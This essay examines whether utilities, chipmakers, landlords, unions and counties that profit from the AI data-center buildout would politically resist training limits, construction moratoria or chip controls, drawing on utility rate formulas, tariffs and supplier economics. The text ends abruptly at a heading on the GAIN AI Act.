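# Utilities, Chipmakers, Landlords and Local Governments as a Coalition Against AI Slowdowns

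## What an AI slowdown is, and why people outside the AI industry might oppose one

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips that work together as one very large computer. Companies use the chips to create AI models, which is called training, and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Older data centers mostly store files and run websites. AI data centers need far more electricity and land, as Tran explains in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (2026). Data centers use 26 percent of the electricity in Virginia, which has the world's highest concentration of them, compared with 4 percent nationally.

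Most orders for AI data centers come from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, mainly Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Oracle and some AI developers order them too. Oracle and OpenAI, for example, are building a $165 billion complex in New Mexico. Utilities and power-plant owners sell these buyers electricity, and chipmakers such as Nvidia sell them processors, usually the largest single cost. Landowners sell the site, and specialist landlords put up buildings and rent them to the hyperscalers. Electricians and pipefitters earn wages while the work lasts, and counties and states collect taxes, or waive them to attract the project. According to *Big Tech Companies Allocate 3 Trillion Dollars to AI Spending*, in the Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah* (2026), the four hyperscalers and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to leases, buildings, power and equipment,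 and some of the commitments run for decades.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the four hyperscalers' guidance on capital spending for 2026 and gets $720–740 billion. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google about $200 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta about $140 billion. The total is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. These are worldwide figures for whole companies, and they include things like Amazon's warehouses. Levy (2026), in the Associated Press report *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, gives more than $700 billion for the same four companies plus Oracle, on data centers in the United States alone. That is hard to reconcile with Fitzgerald's total, since the companies also build other things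 and build in other countries. The AP figure probably counts all their capital spending, and the true figure for American data centers is lower by some unknown amount, though still very large. For comparison, Tran puts the combined capital spending of the major US automakers, construction-equipment firms, defense contractors and ExxonMobil at $180 billion.

Because the AI buildout pays so many people, some observers expect the groups that benefit to fight attempts to slow AI, and to make slowing it harder than if the AI companies fought alone. Whether this coalition claim holds depends a good deal on what "slowing AI" means.

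### Four kinds of slowdown

A **training limit** is a rule that pauses or caps the training of frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time and take very large amounts of computing to train. Such a rule might forbid any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. Companies could still build data centers under it, because inference (running trained models) needs them too.

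A **construction moratorium** is a temporary ban on permitting or building new data centers. In 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a one-year moratorium that covers only large data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a nationwide pause. A moratorium leaves existing data centers running, and their owners can still use them to train any AI model.

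**Conditions on construction** allow developers to build data centers but require them to pay more or meet standards. Levy lists states that are trying to make data centers pay for their own electricity supply, limit their water use or win community support before they get a permit. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas wants to take away a state tax break worth more than $1 billion a year. Whether these conditions slow construction depends on how much they cost. A hyperscaler in a hurry may be willing to pay, and a condition that reduces local opposition could even speed a project up. At least one governor has proposed a "moratorium" on data-center tax incentives, which is also a condition because anyone willing to pay the tax may still build.

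**Limits on chip sales** restrict who may buy advanced AI chips, or how many. The best-known are the US controls on exports to China, which Washington introduced in 2022 and has revised several times since. They directly reduce chipmakers' sales but don't restrict construction in the US, and American buyers waiting for chips may even benefit.

A group can have a great deal to lose from one kind of slowdown and nothing to lose from another. An electricians' union, for example, has an obvious reason to oppose a construction moratorium but no obvious reason to oppose an export rule.

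### The coalition claim in five steps

Spelled out, the claim has five steps:

1. The buildout pays many groups outside the AI industry.
2. A slowdown would cost those groups money.
3. They act politically to prevent that cost.
4. They act together, and with the AI companies.
5. Their action prevents or weakens restraint.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A landlord may make large profits from data centers and still lose nothing from a moratorium, if a ban on new buildings raises the rent on existing ones. A county may stand to lose revenue but never lobby. Utilities and hyperscalers may both lobby hard, but against each other, over who pays for a new power line. Even groups that lobby together can lose. If each step has an 80 percent chance of holding, given the steps before it, the whole chain has about a one in three chance.

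That arithmetic slightly understates the case for the claim, because the outcome doesn't require every step in the chain. Groups could each block a different rule without coordinating, and restraint would be just as hard to achieve. Officials might also spare an industry that pays so many people, even if nobody asks them to.

### Who organizes, and who does not

The usual explanation for why a utility or a union might defeat the much larger general public comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *collective action*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, Olson (2008) argues that a shared interest does not by itself give anyone a reason to act, because each member enjoys the result whether or not they helped to win it. Suppose a policy is worth *G* to a group of *N* equal members, and the campaign to secure it costs *c*. A member will pay for the campaign alone only if *G/N* is greater than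 *c*. Take a tax break worth $100 million and a campaign that costs $1 million. If ten firms share the gain, each gets $10 million, so any one of them would benefit from paying for the whole campaign. If a million households share the cost of the tax break, each loses $100, and none of them will spend $1 million, or even a free evening, to stop it. Small groups can also bargain over who pays what, since each member notices when another drops out.

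Large groups organize only with what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Unions are his main example, because they can often make membership a condition of employment. The building trades therefore already have an organization when a data center comes up for a vote. Levy describes their members answering complaints at packed town council meetings where executives seldom appear.

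Olson's theory has supported the coalition claim so far, but parts of it count against the claim. When stakes are unequal, the member with the most to gain pays for the collective effort and the rest ride free, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. The hyperscalers and AI developers have by far the most at stake in AI policy. A turbine maker or a landlord who wants no slowdown may sensibly leave the lobbying to them, in which case many would benefit from the lobbying but few would join it. Olson also argued in the 1960s that single industries win tariffs and tax loopholes, while business as a whole has no special success because it is large and divided. A coalition of utilities, chipmakers, landlords, unions and counties looks more like business as a whole than like a single industry. The public is not always large and scattered, either. The people who live beside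 a proposed site are few and have a lot to lose, so by Olson's reasoning they should organize too.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson used these ideas to classify policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or on many, and whether their benefits do. DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982), a review of the 1980 book that contains the scheme, gives Wilson's names for the four resulting categories. The examples below come from *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), by the political scientists Colgan, Green and Hale.

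| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Labor regulation |
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | Antitrust |
| Many | A few | Client politics | Farm subsidies |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Clean air |

A state sales tax exemption for data-center equipment is client politics, because a handful of companies save a great deal and every taxpayer covers a little of it. A limit on AI training is more like clean-air regulation. Its costs would fall on a few developers and their suppliers, and its benefits, if its advocates are right about the risks, would go to nearly everybody. Policies of that kind need someone to mobilize the majority, which has little reason to organize itself.

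Wilson thought the clients' advantage grew with time. In *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* (1975), he argued that a program often begins with a broad coalition and an appeal to the common good, then survives because one group to which it "matters greatly" fends off everyone with a weaker interest. He cited farming, where the number of American farms fell from about 5.6 million to fewer than 3 million between 1950 and 1970, while federal payments to farmers rose from $283 million to $3.2 billion. He allowed that a crisis, a scandal, an unusually large majority or a vigorous president can carry a rule over the objections of the industry it binds. Public anger at data centers may be creating such an exception now, since governors in some states have already halted the sales tax exemption for new projects.

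DeLong credits another reviewer, Peter Schuck, with the objection that the scheme overlooks how often nobody knows in advance how costs and benefits will be distributed. This is a real difficulty with AI, because a utility that cannot tell whether a training limit would reduce its sales has only a weak reason to spend money fighting one.

Colgan, Green and Hale come closest to the coalition claim, although they wrote about climate policy. They describe it as a contest between owners of assets that drive climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. Their definition of assets includes labor, such as a coal miner's skills. How hard owners fight depends on how much the asset matters to them, whether they could lose all of it, and how easily they could get out of it. Colgan and colleagues call it existential politics when an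 owner faces the total loss of a central asset.

They also assume that valuable assets give their owners two kinds of power: instrumental power, which comes from spending money on lobbying, and structural power, which exists without lobbying because policymakers are reluctant to damage something the economy depends on. Tran gives the example of David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who acknowledged that a slowdown in AI-related investment, which made up about 40 percent of US economic growth in 2025, would risk a recession. An official who believes that will hesitate over a slowdown even if no utility lobbies against it. On this assumption, every year of building also increases the owners' power, because it adds to the assets that a slowdown would devalue.

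This applies to some parts of the data center industry more than others, because workers and equipment differ widely in how easily they can move to other uses. An electrician can wire a hospital next, perhaps for lower pay, and a gas turbine can serve any grid, but a substation sized for one campus in a rural county is much harder to reuse. For many suppliers, a slowdown would mean a few bad years but would not come close to threatening their survival.

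The theory's record on climate is also mixed. Van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) observe that owners of threatened assets have mostly failed to mobilize. Ski resorts have rarely become centers of climate action, exposed coastal states keep electing politicians who deny climate change, and banks and insurers still finance fossil fuels. But suppliers to data centers would be losing to a law with a date and a sponsor rather than to a gradual change in the climate, which makes them more like the oil companies, and those did mobilize. Colgan and colleagues cite a figure of more than $200 million a year for climate-related lobbying by the five largest private oil companies. The failure of threatened owners to mobilize therefore counts against the third step less than it first seems to.

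### Weapons contracts as a precedent

American weapons makers have long protected their programs by spreading the spending widely. Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter jet, the standard example, had some 1,400 subcontractors by 2013. In a report that The Dish (2013) excerpted, the journalist Adam Ciralsky wrote that they were dispersed among key congressional districts so that no cost overrun or design flaw could kill the plane. General Bogdan of the Air Force called this "quite frankly a brilliant strategy." On its *Economic Impact* page, Lockheed Martin now claims 1,650 suppliers and more than 290,000 jobs across 49 states and Puerto Rico, though it has every reason to count generously. In a passage reproduced in *Political Engineering and Defense Contracts in the United States*, the journalist James Fallows explained that a $10 million parts contract in one district wins one representative,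 while two $5 million contracts in different districts are twice as good.

Case studies tend to find that legislators fight for the weapons built in their own districts, but most statistical studies find no systematic effect of defense money on how members of Congress treat military spending. In *The American Warfare State*, Rebecca Thorpe reconciles these findings by looking at how much a local economy relies on the military industry. She finds that a critical subset of members, those from places that rely on it heavily, have a strong interest in continued spending. If data centers work the same way, a few dependent communities will defend them fiercely, while the many that get only a little money from them will not care much.

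Wilson doubted that the "military-industrial complex" controlled the size of the military. The Navy shrank from over 1,000 ships in 1955 to 700 about two decades later, and the Air Force from nearly 24,000 aircraft to fewer than 14,000, and presidents decided the totals. Suppliers may be better at saving a particular program than at setting the overall level of spending. If the same is true of AI, the coalition could keep a tax break or a site but might not be able to stop a national limit on training.

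One important difference is that Congress has to keep voting money for the F-35, while hyperscalers pay for data centers themselves. Anyone who wants to slow data centers therefore has to get a new rule passed, which Wilson thought the American separation of powers made difficult in ordinary times. Supporters of data centers mostly need to prevent a vote or win one, rather than win every year as the F-35's supporters must.

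### New construction and existing capacity

The groups that earn money from the buildout would stop earning it at different times. Electricians who wire data centers have an interest in new construction because their wages last only while more buildings go up. Tran notes that data centers create few permanent jobs once construction ends. A county that taxes a finished data center wants it to stay in use, since the revenue continues for as long as it does, provided the county has not given most of that revenue away in tax abatements.

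A one-year construction moratorium takes away electricians' next jobs but doesn't reduce the county's current revenue. A training limit might hurt neither. If demand for inference is strong enough to use the machines freed from training, companies will keep building and the county will keep collecting revenue. If it isn't, electricians will be hurt before the county, because a company loses far less money by dropping a project it hasn't started than by abandoning one it has already paid for.

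## How power utilities profit from data centers

An electric utility earns money from the data centers it already serves, but its profits grow mainly when it builds something new, because of how states set its prices. Most households have only one company that can deliver their electricity, so a state commission decides what that company may charge, and the commission's formula largely determines the company's profit.

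### The profit formula

Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, list what a utility may collect from its customers. They work for the consulting firm E3, and the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, paid for their study. As an equation, the list looks like this:

*Revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)*

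The rate base is the value of the utility's power plants, lines and other investments, minus the depreciation that customers have already paid. Customers also repay operating costs, such as fuel and salaries, but the utility normally makes no profit on these. Its profit comes from the allowed return on the rate base, so it grows only when the rate base or the allowed return does.

Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion power plant, borrows half the money and gets the other half from shareholders. Part of the allowed return covers interest on the loan. The rest goes to the shareholders, and if the commission allows them 10 percent, their profit in the first year is

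$1 billion × 50% × 10% = $50 million.

If the plant lasts 40 years and loses value evenly, customers pay $25 million a year in depreciation, and the rate base shrinks by the same amount. The profit falls to $48.75 million in the second year and $25 million in the twenty-first. Profit over the plant's life totals about $1 billion, on top of the $500 million that shareholders put in and get back.

A utility that stopped building would therefore earn a little less every year. PowerLines, a nonprofit that advocates for energy consumers, argues that the formula leads utilities to prefer expensive projects to cheaper ways of getting more out of the existing grid, such as energy efficiency.

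The allowed return is not guaranteed. Commissions can refuse to let a utility recover money they think it spent unwisely, and over the past five years they have granted 64 percent of the dollars utilities requested in rate increases, up from 52 percent over the previous 20. A utility can also earn more than its allowed return for a while, because prices stay fixed between reviews and it keeps much of the gain if sales exceed the forecast. This happened at Southern Company, which owns Georgia Power, in the third quarter of 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Southern Company Q3 2026 Earnings Beat* (2026) reports that Georgia Power's profit rose 22 percent to $1.52 billion, and the company named data centers as one cause. Hot weather helped more, adding 15 cents to Southern's earnings per share, compared with 11 cents from growth in retail sales.

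Utilities could find plenty to build without data centers, but utility commissions are reluctant to raise household bills to pay for it. Lehmann, Lowrey and Doerr (2026), analysts at S&P Global, think affordability now limits what utilities can earn and build. A large new customer eases that limit because it brings revenue to pay for the new infrastructure. With enough new customers, a utility can earn more and still cut rates, though Patricia Poppe, who runs the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), told investors that people struggle to believe "you can raise profits and lower rates all at the same time."

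### Power companies that gain from scarcity

In some states, independent companies own most of the power plants and sell electricity at market prices. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first, and the most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for every plant. Suppose a plant can generate for $30 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $40. If new data centers push the price to $60, the owner's margin triples without any new investment.

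Some grid operators also hold auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 mostly mid-Atlantic states, has the largest such market. According to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*, PJM's capacity price rose 833 percent between the 2024–25 and 2025–26 delivery years, and another 22 percent the following year. Beer and colleagues attribute about half of the first increase to growing demand, mostly from data centers, and the rest to changes in market rules, plant retirements and other factors.

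These companies have a more complicated stake in data centers than utilities do. They want more data centers, but they don't want other companies to build the power plants that would bring prices back down. They also dislike price caps, and PJM has proposed to hold its cap at about $325 per megawatt-day for two more years instead of letting it rise to $550. No commission guarantees their revenue, so a slowdown that reduced electricity demand would hurt them quickly, except where they have long contracts. Talen Energy has one with Amazon for its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Investors had also expected it to sell power from its Montour gas plant to a large customer, but in February 2026 all three county commissioners voted against the rezoning Talen wanted (Good 2026).

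Utilities that own no power plants gain nothing from high capacity prices. They pass the cost on to their customers and take the complaints.

### What utilities plan to spend

PowerLines reviewed the investor calls of 51 utilities and found that they plan to spend $1.4 trillion through 2030, compared with $1.1 trillion in the five-year plans of a year earlier. PowerLines puts the increase at "more than 21 percent," and Utility Dive, a trade publication, gives about 21 percent. The PowerLines appendix supports this figure, since the 51 plans add up to about $1.36 trillion, 21 percent more than the earlier $1.12 trillion. *U.S. utilities are planning a $1.4 trillion spending spree* (Blum, 2026) gives an increase of more than 27 percent, which comes from dividing the rounded totals. Fourteen of the plans cover less than five years, so the true total is somewhat higher. Lehmann and colleagues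 reach a similar figure, $1.295 trillion for 46 companies.

Of the 51 utilities, 32 named data centers and load growth as a main reason for their spending, 28 named extreme weather and system resilience, and 16 named aging equipment, with many naming more than one. Among the utilities that break their plans down, almost half the money goes to transmission and distribution and only about 30 percent to power plants. Blum adds that most of the growth in recent years was unrelated to AI, although analysts expect data centers to become the leading cause.

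The count probably overstates the role of data centers because it relies on what executives told investors. PowerLines warns that a utility may present a project to investors as growth and later justify it to its regulator as necessary for reliability. The count also doesn't show how much of the spending depends on data centers, which must vary a great deal between companies. Entergy, which serves Louisiana and neighboring states, plans to put 57 percent of its spending into power plants and expects data centers to supply about 60 percent of the growth among its large industrial customers. PG&E, whose equipment has started deadly wildfires, plans to spend 79 percent on lines and poles. A construction moratorium could therefore disrupt Entergy's plans without affecting most of PG&E's.

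American Electric Power (AEP), which operates in 11 states, had customer agreements for 28 gigawatts of new demand and a five-year investment plan of $72 billion, according to *AEP Reports Third-Quarter 2025 Operating Earnings* (American Electric Power, 2025). It expected its rate base to grow 10 percent a year, to $128 billion by 2030, and its earnings to grow 7–9 percent a year. By October 2026, the contracted demand had tripled to 84 gigawatts, including 10.4 gigawatts for a single Ohio data center, and the investment plan had reached $100 billion, according to *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026). Operating earnings in the third quarter of 2026 were $2.23 a share, up from $1.80 a year before, according to *AEP Reports Third-Quarter 2026 Earnings, Expands Capital Plan and Increases Growth Outlook* (American Electric Power, 2026).

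Some of the contracted demand may never arrive. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 gigawatts in ten years, and AEP alone has contracts for more than a third of that. Either the forecast is far too low or developers have reserved more power than they will use.

Southern is more cautious. It had contracts for 17 gigawatts in August 2026 (Lutz, 2026, *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW*). They include a 3.2-gigawatt OpenAI site near Savannah, where up to 1 gigawatt is flexible during peak demand. Southern's five-year spending plan is $85 billion, but it could reach $100 billion if the company builds the next round of power plants itself (Swartz, 2026, *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings*). If Southern buys the power instead, it serves the same data centers but adds less to its rate base.

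Investors reward utilities that have data centers to serve. Good cites a Barclays estimate that utilities now expect earnings per share to grow by about 8 percent a year. Among companies with less new demand, Portland General Electric expects 5–7 percent, and Avista and NorthWestern expect 4–6 percent. Over ten years, earnings growing 8 percent a year more than double, while earnings growing 5 percent a year rise by 63 percent. That gap gives a rough idea of what a utility would lose if data-center construction stopped permanently. A one-year halt would cost far less, and neither halt would reduce the profit on plant already in the rate base, as long as customers keep paying for it.

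### Minimum bills, and who loses when a data center disappoints

A utility that builds for a data center takes a risk, because a power plant lasts for decades and the customer may stop buying power long before then. Most utilities now manage this risk with a **large-load tariff**, a set of prices and terms for customers above a certain size. The tariff usually requires a **minimum-bill contract**, under which the customer pays for most of the power capacity it has reserved, even if it uses less.

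AEP's Ohio subsidiary has a well-known tariff for data centers. Those of 25 megawatts or more must sign up for 12 years, including four years to build up to full power, and need either a strong credit rating or some form of financial security, according to *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariff Presentation* (2025). *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026) reports that they must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Suppose a data center reserves 100 megawatts at $15 per kilowatt per month (an invented price). Its owner owes $1.5 million a month when the site runs at full power and $1.275 million when every computer is off. Turning the computers off also saves the owner the cost of the electricity, but the utility makes little or no profit on that.

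Terms like these are recent, so older data centers may have much looser contracts. Utility Dive, summarizing a brief by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, reports that tariffs proposed before 2025 had an average minimum term of five years, and later ones 12 years. Beer and colleagues count 38 new large-load tariffs with such protections since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 or 2026. E3's *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (2026) explains that under a tariff without a minimum, the bill follows the customer's use. The utility or its other customers then carry the risk.

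What a slowdown would cost a utility depends on when it interrupts a project.

If a developer cancels a data center before the utility has started work, the utility loses only the profit it hoped for. Once work has started, somebody has to pay for the half-finished lines and plants. In AEP's Ohio territory, the developer must pay all the construction costs if it cancels or delays by more than 12 months, according to Latitude Media's *The unsettled landscape of large load tariffs*. The contract would determine whether the developer still owed those costs if a government moratorium caused the delay.

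A utility may also be unable to collect what a developer has promised to pay if the developer fails. In Texas, AEP's management says it holds nearly $2 billion in cash or collateral against 45 gigawatts of planned demand, according to a summary on Webull. That is about $44,000 per megawatt, which probably wouldn't cover much of the loss if many developers failed after AEP had built for them. The commission would then have to divide the remaining loss between shareholders and customers. Utilities can normally recover only the cost of equipment that is "used and useful," so shareholders might lose money on a plant with no customer. But Beer and colleagues acknowledge that customers bear much of the long-term investment risk in states where one utility owns both the plants and the wires.

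**If the data center is built but stands idle,** the owner loses most, because it owes the minimum bill on top of the cost of the building and the chips. The utility loses almost nothing until the contract ends, but it may not have recovered the cost of its plant by then. If the $1 billion plant in the earlier example served one data center on a 12-year contract, $700 million of its cost would still be in the rate base when the contract ran out. Even a 20-year contract, among the longest on offer, would leave $500 million. If no other customer wants the power by then, shareholders or households will have to cover the remaining cost, and the utility will ask the commission to charge households.

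A utility sells capacity and electricity to a data center, so it earns the same whether the chips train a frontier model or answer users' questions. A training limit would hurt utilities only if it led companies to order fewer data centers.

That effect would vary by region. Developers are choosing states such as Ohio, Pennsylvania, Louisiana and Mississippi for land and available power, particularly for large training sites, according to Electric Power Research Institute findings reported by Power Magazine. Utilities there stand to lose more from a training limit than those in northern Virginia, where data centers also do a lot of ordinary cloud computing. Even so, the threat is indirect and hard to estimate, whereas a construction moratorium would stop a utility's new projects on a known date.

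### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), promising to keep the cost of data centers off household bills. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" enough new power supply for their data centers and to pay for all the grid upgrades the sites require. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not," which amounts to a minimum bill. They made two further promises, about local jobs and the use of backup generators in emergencies.

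The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) describes the pledge as a guarantee that data centers will not increase household electricity costs. The guarantee is weak because the pledge is voluntary, and Power Magazine found no penalties, no independent audits and no agreed way to work out whether a company has paid enough. The pledge also does little about market prices, since a company can pay for a new power plant in full and still drive up everybody's capacity price in the years before the plant opens. Anthropic, which did not sign, has gone further on this point by promising to cover price increases that its demand causes in the meantime.

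How much a utility gains from data centers depends heavily on whether technology companies build, bring or buy their power. If a hyperscaler buys power from a utility's new plant, the plant goes into the rate base, but the utility loses the chance to make that investment if the hyperscaler builds its own. Oracle, for example, has arranged 2.3 gigawatts of gas generators for sites in Texas. Ownership matters for grid upgrades too. Commissions normally exclude equipment from the rate base if a customer has paid for it up front, so a utility would rather finance a substation itself and charge the data center for it over many years. Utilities and hyperscalers can therefore disagree about who should own the equipment even when they agree that households shouldn't pay for it.

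Some utilities are trying to profit from data centers without charging households for the new power plants. Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO) has a sister company that builds plants only for very large customers, starting with two gas plants and a battery for Amazon. Their parent company keeps the investment, and the plants stay out of the rate base that households pay for. AEP's chief executive has called a similar structure "very intriguing."

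In July 2026 President Trump announced nearly 200 more signers of the pledge, including utilities and 23 Republican governors, according to States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026). That week a House committee approved a bill that would have state regulators consider similar rules. The utilities give up little by signing, since most already want long contracts and minimum bills.

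### The dispute over household bills

Utilities argue that data centers can make electricity cheaper for everyone. Drew Maloney, head of the Edison Electric Institute, their trade group, told Utility Dive that with more customers "we can share the fixed costs more broadly." Consumer advocates expect the utilities' spending plans to raise prices instead. "Utilities can't spend that much money without substantial increases to consumers," said David Springe, who leads the national association of state consumer advocates, in Tomich (2026), *Utilities pledge affordability while spending billions on grid upgrades*.

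Data centers can lower or raise other customers' rates, depending on what the new equipment costs. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, for an average fixed cost of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data centers then add 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours of sales. If serving them adds $100 million a year to fixed costs, the average falls to 8.8 cents. If it adds $400 million, the average rises to 11.2 cents. The break-even point is $250 million. A utility with spare capacity will add less than that, but one that has to build new plants at today's prices may well add more. In that case, households are protected only if the data centers pay a higher rate of their own.

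The evidence so far mostly favors the utilities. Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers. An earlier E3 study of Amazon sites in four utility territories found that each site paid on average $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. Texas and Virginia, where demand grew most, had some of the smallest rate increases. The Data Center Coalition reviewed Beer and colleagues' paper before publication, which is a reason for caution, but they are fairly open about its weaknesses: few studies exist, most are retrospective, and many show only correlations. One working paper, from Georgia Tech, found that rates rose slightly on average after a county's first data center.

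The most serious weakness is the focus on the past. Utilities served earlier data centers partly with existing plants and lines, but AEP and Southern now have to build new ones for customers that each use as much power as a city. Even so, Entergy's executives estimate that its data-center contracts will offset about $5 billion of other customers' costs, or more than $5 a month for the average household. Those savings depend on the data centers staying for the life of the contracts.

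PJM is the clearest case in which households have already paid for data center demand. All customers in a PJM zone pay the same capacity price, so the operator cannot charge data centers alone for the extra cost they cause. Residential rates rose 18.4 percent in Maryland and 17.5 percent in Pennsylvania in the year to October 2025, the largest increases in the country, according to an analysis that the Edison Electric Institute itself commissioned. Most utilities in both states own no power plants and pass capacity costs on to customers. Dominion's customers in Virginia faced a similar jump in the capacity price, but their bills changed little because Dominion owns its power plants.

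The advocates' most striking figure is less reliable. PowerLines estimates that households could pay for more than $0.7 trillion of the $1.4 trillion in planned spending, because they now account for 47 percent of what Americans spend on electricity. But 47 percent of $1.4 trillion is about $0.66 trillion. The estimate also depends on households continuing to pay the same share, which large-load tariffs are meant to change. PowerLines also points to a close correlation between utilities' capital spending and residential prices from 2016 to 2025, but almost any two things that rose over that decade would be correlated.

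Data centers have probably not raised most Americans' bills much so far, but they have raised them noticeably in parts of PJM. The larger risk is of future increases in places where utilities build for customers who then cancel or leave when their contracts end. Stephen Smith of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy told Utility Dive that some of the demand forecasts in the Southeast are "pure speculation."

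Georgia's utility commission approved six rate increases in recent years, which together added about $43 to the average monthly bill. In November 2026, Democrats who had campaigned on high bills and closer scrutiny of data-center contracts won a majority on the commission for the first time in decades, and the state elected a governor who had proposed a temporary moratorium. Southern's chief executive said he felt "pretty confident about what we have in place" (Lutz, 2026, *Southern Co. eyes $100B spending plan*). Across the industry, however, executives shifted from promoting their data-center pipelines to stressing other sources of growth and their concern about bills (Lutz, 2026, *2026 Q3 earnings roundup*).

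Utilities have good reason to worry about customers' bills, since the commissions that hear complaints about them also set the allowed return. AEP expected a rate base of $128 billion for 2030. If shareholders financed half of it, a cut of one percentage point in the allowed return on equity across the company would reduce AEP's earnings by $640 million a year. To earn that much from new construction, at a 10 percent return on equity and with the same financing, AEP would have to build $12.8 billion of plant. A utility might therefore sensibly accept strict conditions on data centers, or even a short moratorium in one state, to keep its regulators friendly.

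## What chipmakers and equipment suppliers stand to lose

A chipmaker earns money on each chip once, at the sale, so its income depends on how fast customers add and replace equipment. A slowdown would therefore reduce Nvidia's profits much sooner than a utility's, because a utility can earn a return for decades on a power plant it has already built.

### Nvidia's dependence on data centers

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of that revenue, or 93 percent. Operating income was $77.5 billion.

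Hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion of the data-center total, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing. Smaller cloud companies, manufacturers and other businesses spent the remaining $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year before. The growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share of data-center sales fell from about 69 percent to 56 percent in a year. Nvidia has good reason to welcome the change, because Amazon and Google design their own AI chips and could buy fewer of Nvidia's.

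Nvidia has also committed to buy $390 billion from its suppliers, up from $279 billion. At a gross margin of 74.8 percent, the products it sold last quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so the commitments equal more than three years of costs at that pace. Nvidia is clearly counting on much higher sales. If orders stopped, it could owe money for parts it had no use for, although some of the contracts may allow cancellation.

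Nvidia's growth may be about to slow anyway. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, up 12 percent. That quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would grow only about 4 percent, compared with 20 percent in the quarter before. Companies often forecast cautiously, so actual sales may well be higher.

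### Why slower growth is enough to hurt a supplier

A supplier's orders come from two sources:

*orders in a year = increase in installed equipment + replacement of old equipment*

Suppose data centers have 1,000 units of some kind of equipment and expand to 1,500 within a year. If the equipment lasts five years, and owners replace a fifth of the starting stock each year, the supplier sells 500 units for expansion and 200 as replacements, or 700 in all. If it lasts 30 years, the supplier sells only 33 replacements, for a total of 533. The table shows what happens to sales in the following year.

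| Growth in installed equipment the next year | Sales if equipment lasts 5 years | Sales if equipment lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 600 (down 14 percent) | 350 (down 34 percent) |
| None | 300 (down 57 percent) | 50 (down 91 percent) |

In the first row, the supplier's sales fall even though data centers are still expanding by a fifth. A supplier might therefore oppose a rule that only slows construction, while a landlord or a county would keep all its current income under such a rule.

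AI chips are closer to the five-year case. Replacement sales protect a chipmaker somewhat, but less than the table suggests, because most of the chips now in use are new and won't need replacing for a few years. A construction moratorium normally leaves owners free to put new chips into old buildings. It may even encourage this, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity and an owner who cannot build has no other way to expand. Nvidia also sells worldwide, so it can sell its chips elsewhere if one state stops construction.

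Makers of turbines, transformers and cooling systems have less replacement demand, but many have long order books. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and grid equipment, reported a backlog of about $150 billion at the end of 2025, compared with revenue of about $38 billion that year. More than half of the backlog was for servicing equipment, so the company has an interest in existing capacity as well as new construction. Its orders and reservations for gas turbines came to 83 gigawatts, or about four years of production at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in 2026.

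Vertiv, which makes cooling and power equipment and gets most of its revenue from data centers, is more exposed. It reported a $15 billion backlog at the end of 2025 and about $10.2 billion in sales for the year. If new orders had stopped then and Vertiv had kept shipping at the same rate, the backlog would have lasted about 18 months.

A one-year pause in new permits would therefore leave GE Vernova and Vertiv with plenty of work. They would be less protected if the rule also stopped work at sites with permits, because customers would then ask to postpone deliveries. GE Vernova could probably offer a canceled turbine to a utility further back in the queue, but Vertiv would find it harder to find another buyer for cooling equipment meant for AI chips.

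Suppliers have strong reasons to want construction to continue. Chip policy is the easiest place to see whether they act on those interests, and whether they do so together with the AI companies, because Congress has fought over actual rules there for two years.

### The GAIN AI Act

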